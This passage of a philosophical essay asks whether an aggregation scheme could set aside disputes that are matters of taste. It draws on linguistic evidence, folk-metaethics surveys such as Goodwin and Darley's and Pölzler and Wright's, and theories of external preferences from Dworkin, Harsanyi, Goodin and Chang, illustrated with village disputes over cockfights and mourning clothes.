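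The paper attributes the rarity of "find" with moral words to a quirk of English: "I think" can introduce either a factual belief or a subjective attitude. Other languages have separate verbs for the attitude, so subtitles show which verb translators chose. In 15 relevant English lines containing "think" and "immoral", Swedish translators used the subjective verb *tycka* 11 times. In 40 such lines, French translators used *trouver*, "to find", 14 times and *penser*, "to think", 12 times. The Swedish result is fairly clear, though Swedish has no direct counterpart to "think" that translators could have used instead of *tycka*. The French result is weak, and it reverses if we add the lines with "ethical" and "unethical", which bring the totals to 20 for *trouver* and 22 for *penser*.

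The two sides are partly answering different questions. Comparing "tasty" with "vegetarian" tests whether speakers treat something as a plain matter of fact, and comparing "find" with "consider" tests whether a judgement rests on experience. *The presumption of Realism* accepts that its conclusion is compatible with moral words differing from taste words. Moral talk probably differs both from talk about food and from talk about people's heights.

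Passing the "find" test therefore can't show that a disagreement is a matter of taste. In *Evaluational Adjectives*, Silk groups taste, aesthetic and moral words together partly because they all pass the test, but the group also includes words for evaluating evidence and belief. A doctor can find one diagnosis more plausible than another, but that doesn't make the diagnosis a matter of taste.

### Beauty as a middle case

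People argue about paintings and buildings as if somebody could be wrong, but they also say that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. On McNally and Stojanovic's tests, "beautiful" behaves more like "good" than like "tasty". "Miró's work looks beautiful to me" sounds odd, and "beautiful" accounted for only four of the 2,353 uses with "find". Sorting disagreements by these tests would therefore group disagreements about whether a vase is beautiful with disagreements about whether lying is wrong.

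People can argue more about beauty than about parsley, because a thing can be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Suppose two members of the village association are choosing a memorial and agree on every detail of the candidates. Both give a mosaic 9 for colour and 4 for composition, and a carving 5 for colour and 7 for composition. Each will prefer the mosaic if they give colour more than three sevenths of the weight, and the carving if they give it less. They can argue about the weights, and perhaps change each other's minds, without either having missed anything about the two works.

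Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, explains how aesthetic judgements can be open to correction and still depend on the person. A concept is *judge-dependent* if a person can correctly apply it to an object exactly when that person is disposed to respond to the object in a certain way under favourable conditions. For "funny" the response is amusement, and for "beautiful" it is a kind of pleasure. Colour concepts arguably fit this definition too. Competent judges of colour in good conditions must roughly agree about what is red, but Kölbel thinks competent judges of beauty needn't agree about what is beautiful.

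Because of the reference to favourable conditions, a member who saw the mosaic only in bad light may be wrong about it by their own standard, and another member can help by pointing this out. It would therefore make sense for the association to discuss the designs before voting and then treat any remaining disagreement as one of taste. Kölbel considers a parallel argument for moral judgements but finds it "much less clear cut".

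### Could grammar tell a scheme what to do?

Grammar, like Enoch's tests, is at best evidence of what kind of claim speakers mean to make. People who talk about witches mean to describe the world, even though witches don't exist. *The presumption of Realism* grants that nobody can infer directly from how people talk whether moral facts exist.

Wording would also be easy to misread or manipulate. "Disgusting" behaves like a taste word, but an opponent of the cockfights might well call them disgusting, and the association shouldn't ignore the objection because of the adjective. Complaints about taste can also be put in moral language. Stojanovic studied an online discussion of why people hate hipsters, where some of the complaints were about clothes and fashion. But people generally think it wrong to hate someone for their looks, so the critics called hipsters insincere, arrogant and hypocritical.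 If a scheme gave more weight to complaints in moral language, people who disliked a style of dress would have even more reason to use it.

Suppose, though, that moral claims really are true only relative to a standard. *Beyond minimalism* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this view, which parallel the contextualist and relativist accounts of taste. On the first, "cockfighting is wrong" expresses different claims in different contexts. On the second, it expresses a single claim that can be true by one standard and false by another. On either version, the sixty supporters and the forty opponents might all be right by their own standards, and under the rule the association would have to set the dispute aside.

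The opponents could accept this view of moral truth and still reject the rule, because their standard forbids anyone to hold cockfights. The association can't get from "neither side is mistaken" to "leave it to each member" without a moral principle about when people may impose their standards on others. If moral claims are relative, that principle is also true only by some standards, and the opponents' standard may not be one of them.

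The rule also fails in the other direction, because people can be mistaken about something that a scheme should still leave to them. A villager might wear white to the ceremony, wrongly believing it was the dead man's favourite colour. Somebody could correct the mistake, but the association would still have no reason to vote on what the villager wears.

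## Where do ordinary people draw the line, and could a scheme adopt it?

Grammar is only indirect evidence of how people regard moral disagreements, but psychologists have also asked them. Philosophers long assumed that people without philosophical training treat moral claims as objective, a tendency called folk objectivism. If people do treat claims about cruelty and justice as objective, and claims about food and music as matters of taste, a designer could draw the line where they do without settling whether they are right. The people the scheme serves would then have little reason to object to where the line fell.

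### Fifty students and twenty-six statements

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, conventions and tastes. One factual statement was that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and one ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The conventions included not wearing pyjamas to a seminar, and the tastes included whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and marked it as true, false or "an opinion or attitude".

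For each student, the experimenter chose five statements on which that student had a strong view, two of them ethical and one of each other kind. The students then learned that someone else strongly disagreed with them about each statement. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither person was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken, or they could write in another answer.

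Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a scale from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called the statement true or false and thought the other person mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and thought neither person need be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. Some students called a statement true or false but thought neither person need be mistaken. This makes philosophical sense, since a subjectivist can hold that a moral claim is true for one person but not for another. Calling a statement an opinion while thinking the other person surely mistaken is harder to make sense of, but 17 of the 100 answers about ethical statements took that form, compared with 11 that took the first.

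The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for tastes. In a second experiment, with 76 people, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer about the statement's truth, instead of offering the choice between "true", "false" and "opinion". The averages were 2.70 for facts, 2.60 for ethics, 1.97 for conventions and 1.43 for tastes.

These figures put ethics close to fact and far from taste, which seems to be what a designer would want, but they depend heavily on which statements the students had to defend. The experimenter chose statements that students felt strongly about, so nine tenths of the ethical ones in the first experiment concerned cheating on a lifeguard exam, robbing a bank or opening fire on a crowded street. Nobody had to respond to a person who disagreed about abortion. The statements about convention at this stage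 all concerned classroom manners, such as pyjamas, first names and talking in lectures. So the averages mostly compare the students' firmest moral condemnations with their views on classroom manners.

The earlier ratings cover every statement and vary much more. Only 13 of the 50 students treated all their ethical statements alike, and in the second experiment only 9 of 76 did. The rest regarded some moral claims as true or false and others as opinions, a pattern called *metaethical pluralism*.

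Strength of conviction doesn't fully explain which claims the students called opinions. They agreed slightly more strongly that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush (5.52 out of 6) than that giving anonymously to charity is good (5.42). Yet 88 percent called the claim about Clinton an opinion, while only 64 percent said the same of the claim about charity.

The answers may also have varied because the students did not consider all the "ethical" statements to be about ethics. The psychologist Jennifer Wright and colleagues repeated the questions in 2013 but let participants decide which statements were moral. According to *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), large minorities did not class abortion, bank robbery or shooting at a crowd as moral issues. But Pölzler and Wright report that the share of objectivist answers still ranged from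 5 to 85 percent among the statements that most participants classed as moral.

### A rule based on the word "opinion"

An aggregation scheme could set aside any statement that most people call an opinion. Goodwin and Darley's results show which statements it would set aside if it polled only their students. The table gives the share who called each statement an opinion in the first experiment, and the share who said in the second that it could have no correct answer.

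| Statement | "Opinion", experiment 1 | "No correct answer", experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sinatra was a better singer than Bolton | 97% | 83% |
| Research on embryonic stem cells is permissible | 94% | 76% |
| Early abortion is permissible for any reason | 92% | 78% |
| Helping a terminally ill friend to die is permissible | 90% | 83% |
| Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown | 84% | 75% |
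| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 64% | 47% |
| Lying in court to protect a friend charged with murder is permissible | 56% | 34% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 46% | 21% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 39% | 17% |
| Driving through a red light when late for work is wrong | 20% | 15% |

The rule works well at the extremes, leaving the comparison of singers to each listener and bank robbery to collective decision. But it also excludes abortion, assisted dying and stem cell research from collective decision, and these are among the disputes for which a society most needs a procedure. Leaving abortion to each person is also the policy that one side wanted, as with the cockfights in the village barn.

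The rule keeps the red-light convention, which is sensible because drivers need a shared practice and people die when others ignore it. Goodwin and Darley call such conventions essentially arbitrary but very important to observe once a society has adopted them. However, the students weren't using "opinion" to separate conventions from morality, since on average they called the ethical statements opinions 62 percent of the time and the conventions only 44 percent.

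The results in the middle of the table are more worrying. Applied to the first experiment, the rule would let witnesses in a murder trial decide for themselves whether to lie for a friend. It would treat racial discrimination as a substantive matter, but only narrowly, since 23 of the 50 students called that statement an opinion and three more would have made it a matter of taste. With the second experiment's wording, the rule would leave both false testimony and charity to collective decision. The two experiments had different participants, but it would still be odd if a questionnaire's wording decided whether perjury was a matter of taste.

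Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. Any threshold low enough to set aside the comparison of Shakespeare with Dan Brown, at 84 percent, also sets aside abortion, assisted dying and stem cell research. A threshold high enough to keep stem cell research, above 94 percent, sets aside only four of the nine statements about taste. The students' answers place the contested moral issues among the matters of taste rather than between taste and fact.

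People call something an opinion for different reasons, which may be part of the trouble. A student might have meant that people disagree about abortion, that nobody can prove the answer, that the student was unsure, or that each woman should decide for herself. Only the last comes close to a reason for setting the dispute aside.

The questionnaire also covers only half of what makes something a matter of taste. Participants say whether anybody is mistaken, but not whether anybody is entitled to expect others to share their attitude. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which the two differ. Some Jews may believe that eating pork is objectively wrong, but only for Jews. And someone might think it wrong for any radio station to play Britney Spears, while admitting that this rests only on personal distaste. A scheme should probably leave both matters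 to individuals, but a survey about objectivity would put them in different categories.

### Judges from the Amazon and from outer space

Goodwin and Darley's students disagreed with someone from an earlier test, who was presumably much like them. In 2011 the philosopher Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked what happens when the two sides have less in common. In one of their stories, Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a random passer-by. An American judges this wrong, and a second judge thinks it permissible. Depending on the version, the second judge is another American, a member of a warrior culture in the Amazon rainforest, or an alien whose species feels no love or pain and cares only about reshaping things into pentagons.

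Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the judges must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one was American and the other Amazonian, and 3.2 when one was American and the other an alien. If people reason this way, a scheme that adopted their line would have to set aside more disagreements as it included more cultures, and would eventually treat even disagreement about random stabbings as a matter of taste.

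Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants imagined the two judges evaluating different acts. An Amazonian judge, for example, might take the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had consented. Both judges could then be right without any relativism. When Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 people, the averages again fell, from 5.8 to 4.9 to 4.3. They also asked participants whether they had assumed that the second judge understood that people don't want to be stabbed or killed. Agreement with that fell more steeply, from 5.7 to 4.5 to 3.4.

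This supports the suspicion but explains only part of the difference. After Sousa and colleagues adjusted statistically for what participants had assumed about the second judge's understanding, the difference between the alien and the second American shrank only from about 1.5 points to 1.1. They suggest that participants may have made other assumptions that the adjustment didn't include.

They then rewrote the story so that the victim was "innocent" and the stabbing was against the victim's will. The second judge thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong", which ruled out a simple mistake about American customs. The 244 participants could say that only the first judge, an American, was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. Going by the test statistics, about 82 percent thought only the first judge was correct when the second was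 also American, about 74 percent when the second came from the Amazon, and about half when the second was the alien. The difference between the American and Amazon cases was not statistically significant.

In a further study, Sousa and colleagues varied the alien's capacity to understand the harmful act and found high rates of objectivism. In the last two studies, they varied whether the harm seemed unjust. They conclude that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they think it involves injustice, no matter who disagrees.

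Cultural distance therefore seems to matter much less than Sarkissian and colleagues' averages suggested, at least between human beings. A designer needn't worry that people will call random stabbings a matter of taste just because someone from another continent defends them, but an aggregation scheme isn't needed to settle whether those are acceptable. The cockfights are harder to classify, because opponents see an injustice to the birds and supporters don't. If perceived injustice is what makes people treat a question as objective, the two sides will classify the dispute differently for the same reason that they disagree about it.

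### Why the measures disagree

Some later results point strongly the other way. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, taught participants the difference between a moral claim, such as "eating meat is wrong", and a claim about the nature of morality. They tested whether participants had understood, and excluded 55 of the 172 for inattention, haste, copied explanations and similar failings. The remaining 117 answered two sets of questions, one about morality in general and one about whichever of ten statements they considered moral. Participants took 45 minutes on average.

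Participants denied that there are objective moral truths in 77 percent of their answers about morality in general and 89 percent of their answers about particular statements. In their separate review of the field, Pölzler and Wright report 87 and 92 percent, because they also count the answer that morality depends on God's will as non-objectivist. Half the participants gave consistently non-objectivist answers, and none gave consistently objectivist ones.

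Goodwin and Darley's second experiment seems hard to reconcile with this, since 79 percent of participants said there could be a correct answer about racial discrimination. But much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A cultural relativist judges moral claims by a culture's prevailing view, so when two members of the same culture disagree, the relativist will say that one of them is wrong, as an objectivist would.

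Goodwin and Darley couldn't tell objectivist answers from culturally relativist ones. Pölzler and Wright could, because they asked a second question of anyone who said that one side was wrong. In that question, the two people came from cultures with opposite views. If necessary, a third question made them subject to different divine commands. For a statement about racial discrimination in hiring, only about 3 percent of answers counted as objectivist after these questions. Another 41 percent were culturally relativist, and the older scoring would have counted these as objectivist too, for a total of 44 percent. Over all ten statements, rescoring the answers in the older way raised the objectivist share from 11 to 40 percent.

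The older scoring may be more useful for a scheme that serves a single community. A relativist villager believes that one side of the village's dispute over cockfights is mistaken, so she has no more reason than an objectivist to let each villager decide individually. The difference between relativists and objectivists begins to matter when a scheme covers several cultures.

The answer options may also have favoured non-objectivism, as Pölzler and Wright acknowledge. One task offered six theories of morality, four of them non-objectivist. Random choice would have produced a non-objectivist answer 67 percent of the time, and participants gave one 68 percent of the time. Random choice can't account for everything, because more participants were consistently non-objectivist than chance would predict, and their written explanations mostly fitted their answers. The ten statements also included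 nothing as extreme as murder or rape.

In what is perhaps the most useful task for a designer, participants chose what morality most resembles. Social convention got 46 percent, personal taste or preference 28 percent, religion 11 percent, and science or mathematics 10 percent. So although 89 percent of answers in the study were non-objectivist, fewer than a third of participants thought that morality was most like taste. A designer who heard only the 89 percent figure might well conclude that most of them did.

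There is also some doubt about what Goodwin and Darley measured with the word "opinion". They counted it as the subjectivist answer, but Pölzler (2016) argues in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* that subjectivists should not choose it. Subjectivists think that moral sentences are true or false, depending on somebody's attitudes. Only a non-cognitivist, who thinks that moral sentences are neither true nor false because they merely express attitudes, should call them opinions. This is logically correct, but the 94 percent of students who called the stem cell statement an opinion probably had no theory of what moral sentences express.

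Participants may not have had any view about objectivity at all. Pölzler and Wright's review lists this among several remaining worries. Participants may choose whichever answer sounds most reasonable, or call a statement true just to repeat that they agree with it. The subject is also hard to explain. After reading Pölzler and Wright's instructions, only 35 percent of their student participants correctly sorted fourteen sentences into moral claims and claims about morality on the first attempt. Even when an imaginary person explicitly applied a view of morality to all moral issues, 42 percent of participants in a supplementary study by Moss and colleagues thought at least once that the person meant only some of them.

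### What moves people's answers

People's answers also depend on things that should have little to do with whether a question is one of taste. Pölzler and Wright review these influences, and perceived consensus is among the best established. The more widely people think others accept a moral claim, the more objective they consider it. Goodwin and Darley showed in a later study that this effect is causal. When they led people to think that more people agreed about an issue, participants became more objectivist about it.

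Public controversy may lead people to treat even factual claims as opinions. In the 2008 experiment, 28 percent of the Princeton students called the claim that humans evolved from earlier primates an opinion, compared with 2 percent for a claim about Boston's location. Both claims are true, but only the one about evolution is publicly disputed in the United States.

People tend to see condemnation as more objective than praise. The students agreed almost as strongly that giving to charity is good as that robbing a bank is bad, but 61 percent called the claim about robbery true and only 36 percent the claim about charity. The village association might therefore get different classifications from asking about "Cockfighting is wrong" and "Sparing the birds is good", though the two sentences would mean much the same in practice.

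Disgust has a similar effect, though a less certain one than consensus. In experiments by Daryl Cameron and colleagues, people who felt more disgust at another culture's practices took a more objectivist view of them. An aggregation scheme needs the reverse. Distaste for a neighbour's cooking or mourning clothes is about the clearest example of an attitude that should not bind the neighbour, yet the stronger the distaste, the less likely people would be to class it as taste. Pölzler and Wright call the replicability of such experiments unclear and note that some related studies of disgust and moral judgement have failed to replicate.

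Other influences include a desire to punish the person who did the act, arguing to win rather than to learn, and religion. In Goodwin and Darley's first two experiments, the 12 participants who based their ethics on God and doubted that right and wrong could exist without one averaged 2.95 on the three-point scale, while the 84 who did not base their ethics on God averaged 2.43. In a third experiment, with 247 students, basing one's ethics on God predicted objectivism better than merely believing in God did, and political views made no difference. A rule based on people's answers would therefore draw a different line in a devout village than in a secular one. Nearly all these participants were also American, and many were students. Haidt's interviews about harmless offences in Brazil and the United States suggest that students at elite universities draw the line in an unusual place.

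### Tolerance as a motive

Moss and colleagues have a theory that would connect many of these influences. They propose that people call a moral question relative to show that they tolerate disagreement about it, and objective to show that they don't. Saying that taste is subjective can end an argument about food, and saying "that's just your opinion" might end one about euthanasia.

They tested the theory in five studies. In the first, 210 Americans read how a man called John had answered a question about people who disagree morally. Half read that he said at most one answer could be correct, and half that he said each person could be correct by their own standards. Participants considered the relativist John far more tolerant, and also more empathic, of better character and more desirable as a friend, neighbour or colleague. The test statistics imply a difference in perceived tolerance of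 about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a one-sentence change. In the second study, 200 people each rated both kinds of respondent. The results were similar, except that participants now also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

The third study used 44 specific issues. Each of 440 participants rated 16 imaginary people, who agreed or disagreed with the participant about an issue and were objectivist or relativist about it. Participants thought better of a relativist's character when the person disagreed with them, and of an objectivist's when the person agreed. The preference for objectivist allies was strongest on father-daughter incest, racial discrimination and shooting at a crowd, which suggests that people especially want their allies to be firm about serious wrongs.

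In the fourth study, 352 people gave their honest view of whether both sides of a moral disagreement could be right. They then answered twice more, first as if to impress someone who agreed with them about the issue, then as if to impress someone who disagreed. They gave more relativist answers for the opponent and fewer for the ally. When asked what mattered more for making a good impression, 67 percent chose appearing tolerant when the other person was an opponent, but only 21 percent did for an ally.

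The fifth study was the most direct test. Moss and colleagues told some of the 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed with them, or one who disagreed, would see and evaluate their answers. This made no detectable difference to how relativist the answers were. Moss and colleagues suspect that people don't care much what an anonymous stranger online thinks of them, which is plausible. Still, the studies establish only that relativist answers make people seem tolerant and that people know this, not that this knowledge shapes what they ordinarily say.

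If it does, an "opinion" answer would partly be a courtesy to people who disagree. That makes it a poor guide to whether a question concerns taste, because courtesy depends on who is listening. People might also answer differently once the classification had consequences. The sixty villagers who want cockfights would get them if the association set the matter aside, so they would have a strong reason to call it a matter of opinion. Because they are a majority, a vote on how to classify the question would then have the same result as a vote on cockfights.

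### The circle created by consensus

The influence of consensus would be a problem even if everyone answered sincerely. If people call an issue a matter of opinion because they see that others disagree about it, a rule that sets aside matters of opinion will tend to remove the disagreements an aggregation scheme exists to deal with and keep the issues people have already settled.

Suppose each villager considers a moral question objective only if at least 75 of the 100 members give the same answer. Sixty members support the cockfights and 40 oppose them, so the question is a matter of opinion and the association leaves it to each member. If support rose to 80, everyone would agree that the question had a right answer, and most would think the answer was that cockfights are fine. The opponents could get a hearing on the merits only with 75 members on one side or the other, so they would have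 to persuade the village before the association would consider their argument. An objection that only a few people took seriously as a moral one would fail this test until many more did.

The rule could also reinforce itself. When the association announces that cockfighting is a matter of opinion, members may infer that people are divided and become more likely to call it one the next time. Anyone who wanted to protect a practice from scrutiny could then make it look controversial instead of defending it.

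The philosophers Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols have argued that it is reasonable to infer objectivity from consensus. If a question has one right answer, people who think about it should tend to converge, so widespread agreement is some evidence that one exists. Perhaps an individual can sensibly reason like this. But the inference adds little to a scheme that already has everyone's votes, because the votes already show that the village is split sixty to forty, and members were asked to classify the dispute to provide information that the votes don't.

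People's classifications do sometimes add information. Most students agreed that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown and still called it an opinion, so they don't treat every shared attitude as a fact. Ayars and Nichols likewise think that some questions are so plainly relative that no amount of agreement would make people consider them objective. But the classifications help less when people disagree. Average agreement was near the middle of the six-point scale for the claims that Leonardo da Vinci was a better painter than Monet (3.56) and that early abortion is permissible (4.12), and almost everyone called both claims opinions.

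The students' original ratings distinguish the abortion statement from the one about painters better than the word "opinion" does. Goodwin and Darley's standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for the abortion statement and 1.0 for the one about painters. Many students evidently held strong and opposite views about abortion, while most were lukewarm about da Vinci. But this difference only measures how strongly people feel, and people can also feel strongly about matters of taste, such as which football team they support.

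### What the surveys can settle

Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, notes that such surveys mostly capture people's immediate responses, whereas philosophers who say that ordinary people are objectivists usually mean that people would accept objectivism on reflection. Hopster still thinks immediate responses are tentative evidence of reflective ones, partly because people often use moral reasoning to justify what they already felt.

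The findings can be evidence about what moral words mean, since a word's meaning can't easily be very different from what most of its users take it to be. They are much weaker evidence about whether there are moral facts. Physicists would give hardly any weight to public intuitions about particles, and Hopster thinks we would need an argument to show that public intuitions about the nature of morality deserve more.

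Yet some philosophers do rely on such intuitions. Enoch's argument about standing one's ground starts from what most people would think. He has also claimed that ordinary people think only one side of a moral disagreement is right, and that this gives objectivism an initial advantage. Hopster responds by citing experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, in which people accepted that two speakers disagreed morally but denied that at least one of them had to be wrong. These results make it harder to claim that everybody already believes objectivism, though they don't refute it.

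The findings are better evidence of which classifications people will accept than of which ones are correct. If 97 percent of people say that a comparison of singers is an opinion, a scheme can let each person decide with little risk of complaint. If 92 percent say the same about abortion, this suggests that many people don't want to call their opponents mistaken, though they may still object strongly to what those opponents do.

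Hopster also warns philosophers to choose their examples carefully, because people will give far more objectivist answers about a claim like "torturing innocent people is bad" than about a disputed one. The same warning applies to anyone testing an aggregation scheme, since almost any rule will seem to work on the examples of bank robbers and singers. A better test is a statement like the one about lying in court for a friend. In one experiment, 56 percent of students called it an opinion, but in the other only 34 percent said it could have no correct answer.

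## Can the line be drawn by whose life a preference concerns?

When students called early abortion a matter of opinion, some may have meant that each woman should decide for herself. That is a view about who should decide, and people can hold it even if the question has a right answer. It suggests another way to separate matters of taste from other disagreements, by letting people decide about their own lives and giving no weight to their preferences about anyone else's. A designer could apply this rule without a theory of moral language or a survey of popular opinion. Personalised AI systems, which adapt to each user, rely on much the same idea.

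John Stuart Mill gave the idea its best-known defence in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle permits society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). Mill's principle limits what a society may force people to do, but an aggregation scheme also has to decide which preferences to count. Several twentieth-century philosophers and economists proposed rules for that.

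### White clothes and dogfights

Suppose each of the forty villagers who want to wear white at the ceremony would gain 3 units of satisfaction from doing so, and each of the sixty others would lose 2.5 because they disapprove. The gains come to 120 and the losses to 150, so a scheme that adds up all satisfaction gets −30 and requires everyone to wear black. A scheme that ignores the disapproval gets +120 and lets people wear white.

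The philosopher Bernard Williams described a much worse case of the same kind, in which a majority finds the mere presence of a minority very disagreeable. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, adding up satisfaction may favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that nobody's hatred is actually intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that hatred of any intensity can outweigh the suffering if there are enough haters for each victim.

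Giving disapproval a lower weight doesn't help much. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, mention the possibility of giving more weight to satisfaction from "self-regarding" activities than from "other-regarding" ones. If the village counts disapproval at half weight, white wins by 120 to 75. But if forty more disapprovers move in, bringing the total to a hundred, white loses by 125 to 120. The forty people who prefer white are protected from any number of disapprovers only if disapproval has zero weight.

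Suppose that in a neighbouring village forty people would each gain 3 from watching dogfights, and sixty would each lose 2.5 from knowing that the fights take place. The sixty don't attend and don't own the dogs, so their distress is entirely about what other people do. If the scheme ignores it, the total again rises from −30 to +120 and the fights go ahead. The dogs' own preferences aren't counted, so leaving out the sixty people's distress removes the only part of the sum that reflected the dogs' suffering.

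A defender of the rule can reply that the scheme should have counted the dogs. If twenty dogs each lose 10, the total is 120 − 200 = −80, and the association can forbid the fights without counting the objectors' distress. The dogs' losses are also a better reason to forbid the fights, because if the scheme counted the distress but not the dogs, the fights would become acceptable once thirteen of the sixty objectors stopped caring, even though nothing had changed for the dogs.

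But the scheme can include the dogs in the sum only if somebody has already decided that they count, and how much. If each dog's loss is below 6, the sum favors the fights. Some spectators probably think it is, and that is much of what they and the objectors disagree about.

### Three reasons for ignoring a preference

Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

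Dworkin thought utilitarianism was attractive mainly because it treats everyone's preferences equally. If it counts external preferences, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much other people respect them or their way of life. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. In the village, the sixty would be counted once for their preferences about their own clothes and again for their preferences about everyone else's.

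The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring somebody's external preferences undercounts that person and denies them equal concern. Chang agrees that "double counting" begs the question, because the second count is improper only if external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later wrote that he meant the phrase only to summarise his argument.

Dworkin's later version concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A scheme that weighs everyone's preferences equally can't be neutral about this wish, because the wish contradicts the scheme's own principle. This argument is persuasive about the Nazi, but the villagers who dislike white clothes needn't think that the forty matter less than other people, and the opponents of dogfighting don't think that about the spectators. As Chang points out, Dworkin's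 reasoning would also exclude any preference that comes from a rival moral theory, however egalitarian.

The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's volume, excluded preferences for a different reason. He held that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help them hurt somebody else out of malice, so he concluded that a scheme should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. People with such preferences remain members of the moral community, but the scheme doesn't count those preferences.

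Harsanyi's test therefore looks at the motive behind a preference, and an unselfish wish about other people's lives can pass it. In this essay he counted people's concern for their families and friends, though Chang reports that he later came to agree with Dworkin about excluding all external preferences. The two tests can give opposite results:

| What the scheme counts | White at the ceremony | Dogfights, without the dogs |
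|---|---|---|
| All preferences | −30 | −30 |
| No external preferences | +120 | +120 |
| No malicious preferences, if nobody is malicious | −30 | −30 |
| No malicious preferences, if the disapprovers of white and the dogfight spectators are malicious | +120 | −150 |

Harsanyi's test protects the forty only if the sixty are malicious, and most people who want mourners to wear black probably aren't. It does better with the dogfights, because it counts the objectors' sympathy and may exclude the spectators' pleasure. However, the spectators could say they admire the dogs' courage. Harsanyi's argument is also about hurting a third *person*, so extending it to dogs requires a further moral judgement. He knew his list of excluded motives wasn't a general theory. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion.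 Harsanyi says a satisfactory account would be a major step forward.

The political theorist Robert Goodin coined a phrase for all such proposals in the title of his essay *Laundering Preferences* (first published in 1986). The essay contrasts input filters, which stop certain preferences from entering the sum, with output filters, which rule out certain results whatever the sum. Most rights are output filters. Suppose the forty have a right to wear white, and the association votes on where people will stand at the ceremony. The sixty could still use their votes to put everyone in white at the back, whereas an input filter would disregard their disapproval in that vote too. Goodin also thinks that a state disrespects people by counting a degrading preference about them, even if a right later blocks the result.

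Goodin looks to people's own wider preferences for reasons to exclude some of their preferences. Some people wish they didn't have a particular preference, as when a villager is ashamed of a prejudice, and ignoring it gives them what they want on reflection. Others choose without knowing the alternatives. People might also agree to a rule of mutual tolerance, in which each gives up meddling if everyone else does.

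The last of these seems to suit the mourning clothes, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose the village faces ten questions like this one, and each villager is in the minority on four and the majority on six. Under mutual tolerance, each villager would gain 4 × 3 = 12 and lose 6 × 2.5 = 15, so nobody would agree to it. They would agree only if each case of disapproval weighed less than 2, and then the forty would have won even with disapproval counted. For villagers in this position, an agreement to be tolerant has the same result as adding everything up. It can't protect the dogs, since they aren't parties to it.

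Goodin also argues that a sadist implicitly wants public policy to respect other people's dignity. On his account, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's pleasure depends on that dignity being real. Even if this argument works for human victims, it fails for the dogfights, because the spectators' pleasure doesn't depend on anyone recognising the dignity of dogs. Goodin accepts that internal reasons of this kind may not exclude everything we want to exclude, and that we may have to fall back on ideals.

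### Moral convictions about one's own life

Chang reaches a conclusion close to Dworkin's but considers moral, political, altruistic and antisocial preferences separately. A utilitarian can count moral and political preferences without contradiction, because they can think a rival theory is false and still give weight to the wishes of people who believe it. But they would then be deciding partly by popular opinion, and sacrificing some people's own interests to satisfy views that are baseless by utilitarian standards.

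Some preferences favor some people over others without expressing a moral view or malice. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. He isn't asserting a theory, so Dworkin's argument about the Nazi doesn't apply to him, and his motive isn't on Harsanyi's list of hostile motives. Chang would exclude the preference anyway, because an observer with equal concern for everyone wouldn't give weight to unequal concern.

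In another respect, Chang thinks Dworkin excluded too much. Dworkin would also have ignored people's preferences about their own lives if these depended on moral or political views, such as those of an ascetic who consumes less so that others can have more, or of environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. Suppose recycling takes someone 2 units of effort and gives them 3 of satisfaction. If the scheme ignores the satisfaction, recycling looks like a loss of 2, and a planner has a reason to discourage it. Chang finds this illiberal and counts the satisfaction. The economist Michael Hanemann similarly pointed out that no economist ever proposed excluding Catholics who ate fish out of a sense of duty from estimates of the demand for fish.

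On Chang's view, a moral conviction counts when it shapes what people want for themselves, but not when it concerns how others should live. This is sensible for the ceremony, where someone who feels bound to wear black can do so without gaining any power over what others wear. An opponent of dogfighting is also free to stay away from the fights, but wants other people to stop holding them.

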